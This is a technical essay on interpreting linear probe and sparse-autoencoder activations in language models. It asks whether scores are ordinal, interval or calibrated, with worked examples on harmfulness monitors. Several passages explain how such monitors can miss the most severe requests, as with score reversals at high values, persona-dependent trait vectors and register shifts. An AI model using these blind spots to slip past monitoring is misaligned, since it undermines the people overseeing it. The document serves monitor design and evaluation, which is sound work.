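The usual argument for reading activations as amounts comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), interpretability researcher Chris Olah restated it as two properties. The first is that a model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors. The second, "intensity as scaling", is that stretching a concept's vector represents the same concept at a higher intensity. In the sum above, raising a from 2 to 4 would double the vector without changing the concept.

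Olah extended this to concepts that need more than one dimension. For example, models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. On Olah's account, each day would have its own ray from the centre. Moving outward along Tuesday's ray would make Tuesday more intense, and moving around the circle would change the day. Olah also noted that a constant can shift the zero point for all features, and was "not at all confident" that the definitions would last.

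If intensity as scaling holds, a linear probe can measure intensity, but other concepts can shift its reading. Suppose the constant b contributes nothing, hostility has strength 4 along d, and swearing has strength 10 along e, with d·e = 0.1. Taking the dot product of x with d gives 4 + 10 × 0.1 = 5. With no hostility, the reading would still be 1. Such overlaps are common because models store more concepts than they have dimensions, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

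The reading also requires the same direction to work for every kind of input. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, looked for such directions in 46 vision models. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, the change from two to three had a consistent direction in every model. A direction taken from one kind of image did better than chance on another kind in only 47% of cases. If a language model represented threats in email and threats in poetry along different directions, equal scores on the two would not mean equal strength.

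Some features encode a value rather than an intensity. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of latitude in language models. A larger value along such a direction represents a place further north, and it would be odd to say that the place has "more latitude" in the way that a threat has more hostility. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls these features value-coding. If a feature encodes the cosine of an angle, multiplying it by a constant gives the cosine of a different angle or a number that is not a cosine.

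Even where scaling means intensity, it is the intensity of the model's representation, which may not match the degree of the property in the text. Beckmann and Queloz expect the two to correlate for properties that come in degrees, such as loudness or redness, and tests with graded texts can check this. For entities and all-or-nothing properties, they suggest that the activation reflects how far the input "provides evidence for, or renders salient" the concept. Providing evidence for a concept is also different from making it salient. The history of chemical weapons makes its subject salient, while the message about the train provides some evidence of a threat.

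Other definitions also combine the candidates. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature activation as a measure of "how strongly or to what extent" a pattern is present in the input, and *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a non-negative number to denote a feature's "presence". In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, which leaves out degree.

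Some users of sparse autoencoders discard the size of the activation. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find themes in answers to economic surveys, and records only whether each feature was active on any token of an answer. Carlson does this because magnitude is "not a well-understood or highly interpretable quantitative property", a reason the November 2026 revision keeps. Carlson still finds magnitudes useful for choosing the example texts from which a language model works out a feature's meaning. Texts with large activations can be good examples of a concept even if the size of the activation doesn't measure how much of the concept a text contains.

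Researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages from 0 to 10 for their relevance to topics such as brain science, then checked whether the features they had previously associated with those topics activated. Most of the passages rated 9 or 10 did not activate the matching feature on any token. For example, the brain science feature did not activate on a passage about nerve fibre regrowth that was rated 10. Other features were often active on the missed passages, so the model may spread a broad topic over many features. The activation of any one of these features does not measure how relevant the topic is to the text.

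### Activations as distance from a prototype

Oursland (2024) argued in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* that a unit in a network may measure how far an input lies from a learned prototype, so that, contrary to the usual reading, a small activation means a close match. If so, an alarm that fires when a single activation is high would pick out the texts least like the prototype. A trained probe would work better because it could give that activation a negative weight.

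Oursland tested the idea on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Multiplying the activations by anything from 0.1 to 2 left accuracy at about 98% or 99%. Adding a constant did far more damage. Networks with ReLU units kept their accuracy only while the constant stayed between −3% and +2% of the activation's range. Oursland concluded that the networks relied on distances near the decision boundary rather than the size of large activations.

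The experiment is weak evidence against the view that activations measure intensity. Multiplying every activation by the same number scales their contributions to all ten digit scores equally, so the highest score usually stays the highest whatever the activations mean. Adding a constant to every activation affects each digit's score differently because the weights differ. A ratio scale also permits multiplying by a constant but not adding one, so intensities measured from a fixed zero would have produced much the same results. Oursland acknowledged that the test could not rule out intensity, because intensity had no accepted definition.

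### Reading a concept and changing it

Park and colleagues showed that the direction that reveals a concept can differ from the one that changes it. They worked with the last step of a language model, which compares a context vector λ with a vector γ for each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to e raised to the power λ·γ. For two words this gives

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

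The difference between the two word vectors is therefore a reading direction, and its dot product with the context vector λ gives the log-odds that the next word is "queen" rather than "king". If "woman" minus "man" and other such pairs point the same way, we can use one direction g to read gender for all of them. The differences can vary in length, so the same value of λ·g can mean different odds for "king" and "queen" than for the French "roi" and "reine".

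To change gender, a researcher adds a vector to λ, but g may be the wrong one to add. Suppose vectors have only two entries, and the reading directions are (1, 0) for "female" and (1, 1) for "French". Adding (1, 0) to λ raises both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the "female" reading by 1 and leaves the "French" reading unchanged. The intervening direction for "female" is therefore (1, −1), which differs from its reading direction.

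Park and colleagues used pairs of words to estimate reading directions in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then calculated intervening directions from those reading directions. When they added the intervening direction for "female" after the words "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen". The two kinds of direction coincide only after a particular transformation of the space, which the researchers estimated from how the model's word vectors vary.

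Of the four candidates, the reading direction gives the probability that the model's next word will have some property. A text can be extremely hostile while its next word is almost certain to be polite, for example when the model is about to apologise. The size of the effect depends on the intervening direction, which a monitor that only reads activations does not use.

The proofs cover only the final layer. Lee and colleagues note that researchers usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, where no comparable result connects the two directions. A developer who trains a probe at a middle layer therefore can't assume that the probe's weights also give the direction along which the model's behaviour would change.

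## Whether a higher score means more of the concept

If a probe's score is at least ordinal, meaning that more severe threats score higher, a threshold that catches a moderate threat also catches every worse one. Otherwise, some of the worst threats may score below the threshold.

### How to test for order

Judges who haven't seen the scores might grade five messages, ranging from a grumble to a threat to kill and matched for length, topic and amount of swearing. The developer then runs the messages through the model and checks that the score is monotonic in the grade, meaning that it never falls as the grade rises.

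Five messages would be too few, because the result could depend on quirks of those sentences, so a sound test has many texts at each grade. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) cites a 1973 paper by Clark that describes this mistake of treating a sample of texts as if they were the only texts of interest. The texts' wording also needs care. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) criticises earlier studies of emotion in language models because keywords in the test texts could explain the results.

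Holding everything else fixed is often impossible. A death threat and a mild insult, for example, inevitably differ in more than severity. The alternative is to let the other factors vary in a controlled way, as Wilam (2026) does in *Calibrated concept profiles* for neurons that respond to features of the Python programming language. Wilam draws every surrounding factor at the rate it occurs in a reference collection, logs it, and then draws the whole set of prompts a second time. The difference between the two draws shows how much of a reading is noise. In a severity test, a fall in the score between two grades would count against it only if the fall exceeded that noise.

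Researchers usually summarise such tests with Spearman's rank correlation. With n texts and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a text's rank by grade and its rank by score. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Suppose a probe ranks five messages correctly except that it swaps the two most severe. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, the same as if it had swapped the two mildest. An alarm threshold near the top of the range would catch the second-worst message and miss the worst, so a high correlation is not enough. The developer also needs to see where the reversals are.

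### What a high AUC leaves open

A perfect AUC requires only that every positive case score above every negative one, as *LxCIM* (2025) explains, so the order among the harmful requests remains open. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a simple example of what this can hide. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be 1 or 0 in the same way for the food. Compare two scores:

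s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

If α is 0.9, the second score is 0 or 0.9 for reviews that don't praise the service and 1 or 1.9 for reviews that do, depending on whether they praise the food. Both scores therefore have a perfect AUC for service. But among reviews that praise the service, the second score varies only with the food, so a threshold of 1.5 would select only those that praise both. Among harmful texts, a harmfulness probe's score could likewise vary only with swearing.

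Medical researchers often test for detection and severity separately. *Comparator Loss* (2025) derives a severity score from speech recordings. It uses the AUC to check whether the score separates patients with motor neurone disease or Parkinson's disease from healthy speakers, and Spearman's correlation to check whether the score follows clinicians' ratings. In *Seeing Seizures* (2026), ten video models detected seizures in rodents with AUCs between 0.984 and 0.995. Sorting the seizures into five grades of severity was harder, and the AUC was a poor guide to how well a model did it. Two models had nearly the same AUC, 0.941 and 0.939, but they scored 0.560 and 0.657 out of 1 for assigning the correct grade.

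Work on safety probes often tests only detection. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, each on 10 harmful and 10 ordinary prompts, and evaluated them by accuracy and AUC. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) used AUC as its main measure for probes that recognise posts about self-harm. On one of its two datasets, most of the posts the best probes missed involved figurative language, legal or news contexts, or pop culture references. Someone who writes in metaphors may be in as much danger as someone who writes plainly, so those probes may partly measure how explicit a post is.

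### Order among numbers, sizes and images

The evidence of order is better for properties that are easy to grade. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small networks on a hidden ranking, showing them only neighbouring pairs. The networks learned to compare distant pairs as well. With 15 items, the items' positions along the main direction of variation among their vectors had a correlation of 0.96 with the hidden order, so a network can arrange items along a line without being trained on the whole order.

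Singh then looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model trained on ordinary text. For the digits 0 to 9, position along one of the main directions of variation correlated with the digit's value at about 0.81. The correlation was moderate for size words, from "tiny" to "gigantic", and weakest for the months of the year, at 0.41. Each set of words had its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. The digit result is suggestive, but the month result is almost no evidence, because Singh considered the three leading directions, and the best of three random orderings of twelve items would reach about 0.4 by chance.

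Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) ran a larger test on image models in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*. They took seven networks that turn images into vectors and looked for a direction that would sort the images by a graded property. They fitted the direction on some images and tested it on others, then repeated this with untrained networks as a baseline. The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over the seven networks, with a range where there were several datasets.

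| Property | Trained networks | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a person | 0.77 to 0.86 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Number of people in a crowd | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Head tilted up or down | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Attractiveness of a photograph | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| Decade of a photograph | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Head turned left or right | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Head leaning to one side | 0.22 | 0.15 |

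Most of these properties are ordered usefully but imperfectly along one direction, though for the last property the trained networks did only slightly better than the untrained ones. The fits used graded labels, which safety probes rarely have. But two images at opposite extremes, such as a child and an elderly person, were sometimes enough to find a useful direction. This resembles training a safety probe on clear cases of harmful and harmless text, and suggests that such a probe could put the cases in between in roughly the right order.

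Such directions transfer to a different kind of image better for some properties than for others. In the 46 vision models that Sonthalia and colleagues tested, a direction for age did better than chance in 95% of cases, but a direction for the change from dry to wet did so in only 18%.

Developers can also train a model so that its similarity scores follow an order. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) did this for radiology reports in *QureRadEmbed*. In their model, the similarity between descriptions of trace and mild disease is 0.51, compared with 0.26 between trace and moderate and 0.11 between trace and severe. This order was a training target, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn it without that training. The general-purpose model they started from was right 52% of the time, about chance, on an early test of size that involved picking which of two descriptions was closer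 to a third.

Further training disrupted even the order that the radiology model had been trained to produce. After a final round on cases where two properties varied together, the model scored 99.9% on a newer test of size, but its score on an older one fell from 99.8% to 70.7%. A developer who used only the newer test would have concluded that the ordering was nearly perfect.

### Compressed magnitudes

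A score can rank inputs correctly even if the same increase in the concept raises the score less at the top of the range than at the bottom. Human perception works this way. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the size of what they are comparing, so someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 would need about 1,100 grams to notice a difference from 1,000.

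Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for the same pattern inside two language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The stimuli were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres, each in five different sentences. Cacioli averaged the activation vectors over the sentences and measured how far apart the vectors for each pair of magnitudes were. Two of the formulas under test were

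linear: d = a + b·|n₁ − n₂|

logarithmic: d = a + b·|log n₁ − log n₂|

The linear formula was not the best fit at any of the 16 later layers of either model. At Llama's best layers for numbers, the logarithmic formula accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, and the linear one for 14% to 32%. In these models, 10 is therefore about as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. A logarithm always rises, so this compression is compatible with an ordinal scale. But if a probe for the size of an attack had the same compression, its score would rise no more from 100 to 1,000 victims than from 1 to 10.

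The order held only among quantities written the same way. Equal durations in different units had less similar vectors than unequal durations in the same unit, so "120 seconds" may not be near "2 minutes". When Cacioli asked the models which of two durations or distances in mixed units was larger, both did no better than chance. This may reflect trouble converting units rather than an inability to compare magnitudes. Either way, an order found among plainly worded threats may not extend to threats in slang or code.

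### Graded tests of emotions and traits

The graded test closest to safety monitoring is in Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To build an "emotion vector" for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. The vector works like the weights of a probe.

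The researchers then wrote sets of prompts that were nearly identical except for a number. In one set, a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, at doses ranging from safe to dangerous. The researchers read the scores just before the model's reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as the dose increased. This design comes close to the ideal experiment, because toxicology establishes the order of the doses independently of the model and little else in the prompts changed. The story labels named emotions but did not grade their intensity, so the result shows that a direction from ungraded labels can follow a graded quantity.

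This evidence does not establish how reliable the order is across many situations and wordings. The danger of an overdose is also different from the severity of a malicious request, which a misuse monitor would need to rank.

The layer affects whether a score follows the meaning of a text. In early layers, "feeling" an emotion and "not feeling" it gave similar scores at the emotion word. In late layers, the negated version scored nearly zero. Similarly, the "terrified" score differed clearly between prompts about 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol only in the late layers. A probe at an early layer might therefore rank texts by their vocabulary, even if a probe for the same concept at a later layer ranked them by meaning.

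Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the emotion vectors with human ratings of 45 emotion words. The main direction of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people find each emotion, and the second at 0.66 with how intense or arousing they find it. These correlations show how emotions such as "furious" and "wistful" are arranged relative to each other, rather than how angry a particular text is. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) describes such reported links as broad trends rather than a detailed correspondence with human psychology.

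Another comparison used the model's own preferences as the grade. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and rated each activity based on its wins, as in chess. Being trusted with something important rated 2,465, formatting data rated 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people rated 583. The ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the "blissful" score and −0.74 with the "hostile" score. Both correlations are substantial, but each leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and the grades come from the model under test.

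Chen and colleagues identified "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A monitor could use these to track how strongly a model displays a trait, provided that the same direction works across contexts. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* casts doubt on this. It extracted trait vectors again after prompting models to adopt different personas, and found that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness differed materially between personas. Probes also differed in how well they worked. Scores might therefore rank replies correctly when the model acts as its usual assistant, but not when a user has persuaded it to adopt another persona.

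### Circles and ranges

Some concepts cannot have a monotonic score along any single direction. If a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle of radius r, a probe reads

s = r·cos(θ − φ)

where θ is the day's angle and φ is the angle of the probe's direction. With r = 1 and the probe pointing at Monday, the scores from Monday to Sunday are about 1, 0.6, −0.2, −0.9, −0.9, −0.2 and 0.6. They fall until Thursday, and then rise from Friday onwards. Tuesday and Sunday share a score, and changing φ only moves the turning points. Singh likewise attributes the weak result for months to the calendar, in which December is next to January.

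As Cacioli recounts, Levy and Geva found that language models also represent each digit of a number on its own circle, which would put 9 beside 0. Circles are less of a concern for harmfulness, because no natural cycle puts the worst requests next to the most innocent ones.

A feature may also respond only to a middle range of values, which is more troubling for thresholds. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they studied how the model breaks lines of text. To keep lines under a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe recovered that count, accounting for 98.5% of its variation.

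The researchers also used a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 10 million features, ten of which track the count. Each feature's activation rises and then falls over a certain range of counts. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, so usually two are active at once. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges. Together, the ten features trace a twisting curve in six dimensions rather than a straight line.

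Suppose an operator wanted an alarm for long lines and set a threshold on the feature for 35 to 55 characters. The feature might look like a good measure of length in a test on lines of up to 45 characters, but the alarm would not go off on a line of 100. The linear probe avoids this problem because it can give larger weights to activity that signals larger counts. A probe score that rises with the count is therefore no evidence that any single feature does. If a model divided threats by severity in this way, a feature that someone had labelled "threat" after reading moderate examples could miss the most severe ones.

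The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise each count from 1 to 150. Each classifier responded most strongly at its own count and less at neighbouring counts, but its response partly recovered at counts further away. They call this "ringing" and attribute it to packing many distinct values into a few dimensions. A score may therefore not even fall steadily as the value moves away from the target.

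### What weak activations contain

Anthropic's papers on sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024 reported that strong activations of a feature are usually specific to the concept on its label, while weak ones often occur on unrelated text. People who label features by reading only the strongest examples can miss the unrelated text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore also sampled weaker activations, as Anthropic's 2023 paper had. Its two raters examined 30 random features from each autoencoder and looked for a pattern in the 20 strongest examples and throughout the weaker ones. They expected to wrongly accept some features, such as ones that mixed several concepts, and to wrongly reject others.

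*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) uses an adjustable threshold to separate strong activations from weak ones, and keeps only the texts on which a feature's activation exceeds it. A higher threshold leaves fewer features to interpret, but their meanings are clearer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports evidence that autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations produce fewer spurious activations than the basic ReLU design.

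A feature's label can be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still received a high interpretability score. When a feature seems not to follow a concept, part of the reason may be that its label names the wrong concept.

Noisy weak activations don't refute the ordinal claim if it means only that the concept is more likely to be present at higher activations. Suppose reviewers find hostility in 95% of texts with an activation above 8, 60% of those between 4 and 8, and 20% of those between 0 and 4. Texts in the higher groups are then more likely to be hostile. But a small activation can't be read as a small amount of hostility, since four in five texts in the lowest group contain none. A text may also contain the concept without activating the feature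 at all.

### When a very high score points the other way

Even the probability that a request is harmful may not keep rising with the score. Suppose scores are normally distributed within each group, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for harmless requests, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 for harmful ones. The AUC is 0.96, which most developers would consider good.

The evidence in a score s depends on how much more often harmful requests produce it than harmless ones do. Dividing the two normal densities and taking the logarithm gives

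log [p(s | harmful) / p(s | harmless)] = log 2 − 2(s − 2)² + s²/2 = −1.5s² + 8s − 7.31

This curve rises to a peak at a score of 2.67 and then falls. A harmful request is about 29 times as likely as a harmless one to get that score, which is the strongest evidence of harm the probe can give. Harmful and harmless requests are equally likely to get a score of 1.17, and the same is true at 4.16. Above 4.16, a score is evidence that the request is harmless, and a harmless request is about 120 times as likely as a harmful one to score 5. This happens because harmless scores are more spread out, so they reach extreme values more often.

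| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Raising the threshold is the usual way to reduce false alarms, but for this monitor it increases the proportion of correct alarms only up to a threshold of about 2.4. At a threshold of 4, the monitor flags the same tiny share of harmful and harmless requests, so an alarm is no evidence that a request is harmful.

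If harmful and harmless requests were equally common and both kinds of error equally serious, the best rule would be to flag scores between 1.17 and 4.16. A single threshold of 1.17 would do almost as well, because only about 16 harmless requests in a million score above 4.16. The difference is larger when the operator can tolerate few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a single threshold would have to be 3.09 and would catch 1.5% of harmful requests, while flagging only a narrow band of scores around 2.67 would catch 2.9%.

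Real scores need not follow normal distributions, but unequal spreads are plausible. Harmless traffic covers far more subjects than misuse does, and some of it, such as a long history of chemical weapons, could score very high on a probe that responds to the subject. If harmful scores were more spread out, the reversal would be at the bottom, and an extremely low score would be a sign of harm. An operator can look for either pattern by grouping reviewed requests by score and comparing the share that proved harmful in each group. The review has to include requests that raised no alarm, and the groups with extreme scores need enough cases to distinguish a reversal from chance.

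## Whether equal steps in a probe score mean equal steps in evidence

An operator who groups reviewed requests by score can also check whether equal steps in score mean equal steps in evidence, which is a stronger property than order. Suppose that requests scoring about 0 include one harmful request for every harmless one, those scoring about 1 include 2.7, and those scoring about 2 include 7.4. Each one-point increase then multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7, so the score is an interval scale of evidence. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, produces such a score under certain conditions, but probes often violate at least one of them in practice.

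### Log-odds as a measure of evidence

The odds of harm are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Setting p equal to the sigmoid of the score s and solving for s gives

s = log [p / (1 − p)]

If the probability is right, the score is therefore the log-odds of harm.

| Score | Odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
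| 6 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |

Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, and so does raising them from 5 to 6. The first step adds 23 percentage points to the probability, but the second adds only 0.4. Log-odds are the better unit for evidence because independent clues add up on that scale. Two independent clues that each multiply the odds by e together raise the log-odds by 2, whatever the starting value.

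### Two clouds of equal spread

The log-odds rise in a straight line when harmful and harmless activations form two normal clouds of equal spread. Take a single activation z, with mean m₀ for harmless requests, mean m₁ for harmful ones and the same variance v for both. Dividing the two normal densities and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio:

log [p(z | harmful) / p(z | harmless)] = [(z − m₀)² − (z − m₁)²] / 2v

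Both squares contain z², so those terms cancel and leave

(m₁ − m₀)/v × [z − (m₀ + m₁)/2]

If the activation z is normally distributed with the same variance for harmful and harmless requests, the log-likelihood ratio is a constant times z plus another constant. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of harm are this ratio plus log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose the mean activation is 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, the variance is 1, and the two kinds of request are equally common. The log-odds are then 2z − 2, so an activation of 3 gives log-odds of 4, or about a 98% probability of harm.

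The same cancellation works for a whole activation vector x if both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Writing μ₀ and μ₁ for the two mean vectors,

log-odds = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

These log-odds are a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, which is the form of a linear probe. The training penalty is lowest on average when the score equals the true log-odds, so logistic regression finds these weights if it has enough data. Normal clouds are sufficient but not necessary, since logistic regression requires only that the log-odds be a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

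This also gives the score a natural unit, because doubling every score would overstate the evidence. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) shows that if normally distributed scores are correct log-likelihood ratios, the gap between the two class means equals the variance within each class. In the example above, the scores 2z − 2 have means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 4, so they meet this condition. Doubling them would make the gap 8 and the variance 16.

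van Leeuwen and Brümmer tried the equal-spread assumption on a system that judges whether two recordings have the same speaker. They used it to calculate a straight-line map from raw scores to log-likelihood ratios and tested the map on about 10 million pairs of recordings. Its average cost, a measure that penalises wrong statements of evidence, was 0.375. The best possible order-preserving map would have reached 0.370, so the raw scores were very close to an interval scale. They came from a model built on normal distributions, however, which makes this a favourable case.

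### What real probes do to the derivation

*Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) shows that the squared terms don't cancel when the spreads are unequal. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, raising the score from 0 to 1 increased the log-odds by 6.5, while raising it from 2 to 3 increased them by only 0.5. The log-odds also generally follow a curve if harmful requests form several clusters, such as fraud, hacking and weapons, as they may.

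The assumption that training finds the right weights fails when there is too little data. If a probe has at least as many weights as training examples, it can usually separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Doubling all the weights then lowers the training penalty, so the weights keep growing and the sigmoid outputs keep moving toward 0 and 1 until the developer stops training. The size of one unit of probe score therefore depends on when training stopped.

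More data reduces this overconfidence but doesn't remove it. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression gives probabilities that are too extreme even when a logistic model generated the data and there are many more examples than weights. The error is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. Their proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularisation.

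Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, so training no longer finds the weights that best fit the labels. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) reports that logistic regression goes from overconfident to underconfident as this penalty grows. Some strength in between gives about the right unit, but developers usually choose the strength that classifies best. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) proves for a simplified setting that getting the unit right and classifying best require different strengths.

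Reweighting the classes during training shifts a probe's scores because the class proportions in training no longer match those in the traffic it scores. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a small model's answers were correct. Since 81% of the answers in their test were correct, they gave correct answers less weight in training. The probe ranked answers well, with an AUC of 0.88, but its scores understated how often the answers were correct. Alves and Vermeersch attribute this partly to the reweighting and partly to stricter grading of the training answers.

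With three of these departures, equal steps in the score can still mean roughly equal steps in evidence. Reweighting mostly adds a constant to the score, while overconfidence and regularisation mostly change the size of its unit. Unequal spread and multiple clouds make equal score steps represent different amounts of evidence, and changing the unit cannot correct this.

### When harm is rare

Developers often train probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. The base-rate term is then log 1 = 0, so the score is a log-likelihood ratio. In live traffic, the operator has to add the base-rate term:

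log-odds in traffic = s + log [π / (1 − π)]

If the data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a score of 4 means the odds of harm are 55 to 1, a probability of 98%. If harm occurs in only 1 request in 10,000, we must add −9.2 to the score, which gives log-odds of −5.2 and a probability of about 0.5%. At that rate, a request would need a score of 9.2 for harm to be as likely as not.

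Because the correction adds the same amount to every score, a step of 1 still multiplies the odds by e. This holds only if the score distributions for harmful and harmless requests each stay the same. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a tool that predicts antibiotic resistance, makes the same assumption when it adjusts predictions to a hospital's local rate of resistance. For a misuse monitor, the assumption would fail if a security company became a customer and its harmless requests looked like hacking.

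*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) tested emotion classifiers on text collections they had not been trained on and measured the extra error in their predicted probabilities. Correcting for how common each emotion was in the two collections cut this error from 0.112 to 0.055. Adding the best constant to the scores, fitted from labelled examples, cut it to 0.031, and fitting the unit as well reduced it only slightly further, to 0.029. Most of the extra error therefore came from a shift of the whole scale, but only about half came from base rates. Estimating the new base rates without labels made the error slightly worse, so this correction may fail for operators who rarely learn which requests were harmful.

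### Two ways to recalibrate

Recalibration uses a fresh set of labelled cases to fit a map from scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b))), with a > 0

For an overconfident probe, the fit might give a = 0.5 and b = −1. A score of 6 would then mean log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88% instead of 99.8%. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that temperature scaling, another common method, is the special case with b = 0, so it can correct the unit but not a change in the base rate.

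Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability that a request is harmful never falls as the score rises. Suppose five groups of 100 requests, ordered from lowest to highest score, contain 5, 20, 15, 60 and 90 harmful requests. The third group has fewer than the second, so isotonic regression merges the two and gives both a probability of 17.5%. The other groups keep their observed rates of 5%, 60% and 90%.

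Platt scaling allows exactly the changes that an interval scale permits, ax + b with a > 0. Isotonic regression allows any increasing function, as an ordinal scale does, and can also merge neighbouring scores. Comparing the two on new data tests whether equal steps in the score mean equal steps in evidence. If isotonic regression gives clearly better probabilities with many labelled cases, the steps in evidence are probably unequal. With few cases, isotonic regression may do worse only because it fits chance patterns in the data.

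Platt scaling should take the probe's raw score as its input, rather than the sigmoid output. The usual justification for Platt scaling assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal variance in each class, and *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that this assumption doesn't suit numbers confined between 0 and 1.

Neither method reliably helps. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested 21 kinds of classifier on tables of data. Platt scaling reduced log-loss, the penalty used in logistic regression, by 9.75% on average but improved only 49.8% of cases. Part of the harm may have come from setting aside examples for recalibration, which left fewer for training.

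### Measuring calibration error

Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort cases into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |average stated probability in bin k − share of positives in bin k|

where nₖ of the n cases fall in bin k. Suppose 60 cases have a stated probability of 90% and 80% of them are harmful, while 40 cases have a stated probability of 20% and 20% of them are harmful. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

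A score can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. A monitor that gave every request the base rate as its probability would have an ECE of zero. When Alves and Vermeersch asked their model to state its own confidence, the answers had an ECE of 0.07 but an AUC of only 0.57. The linear probe had an ECE of 0.22, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.006 without changing the probe's AUC of 0.88.

### Calibration of a medical probe

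Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested probes that classify medical answers as correct or incorrect. They paired each of 500 exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four registers (writing styles). They trained linear probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, using four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and kept the other 100 questions for testing.

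The probes ranked textbook answers moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.78. The table gives their ECE, averaged over the four models.

| Register | Raw | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
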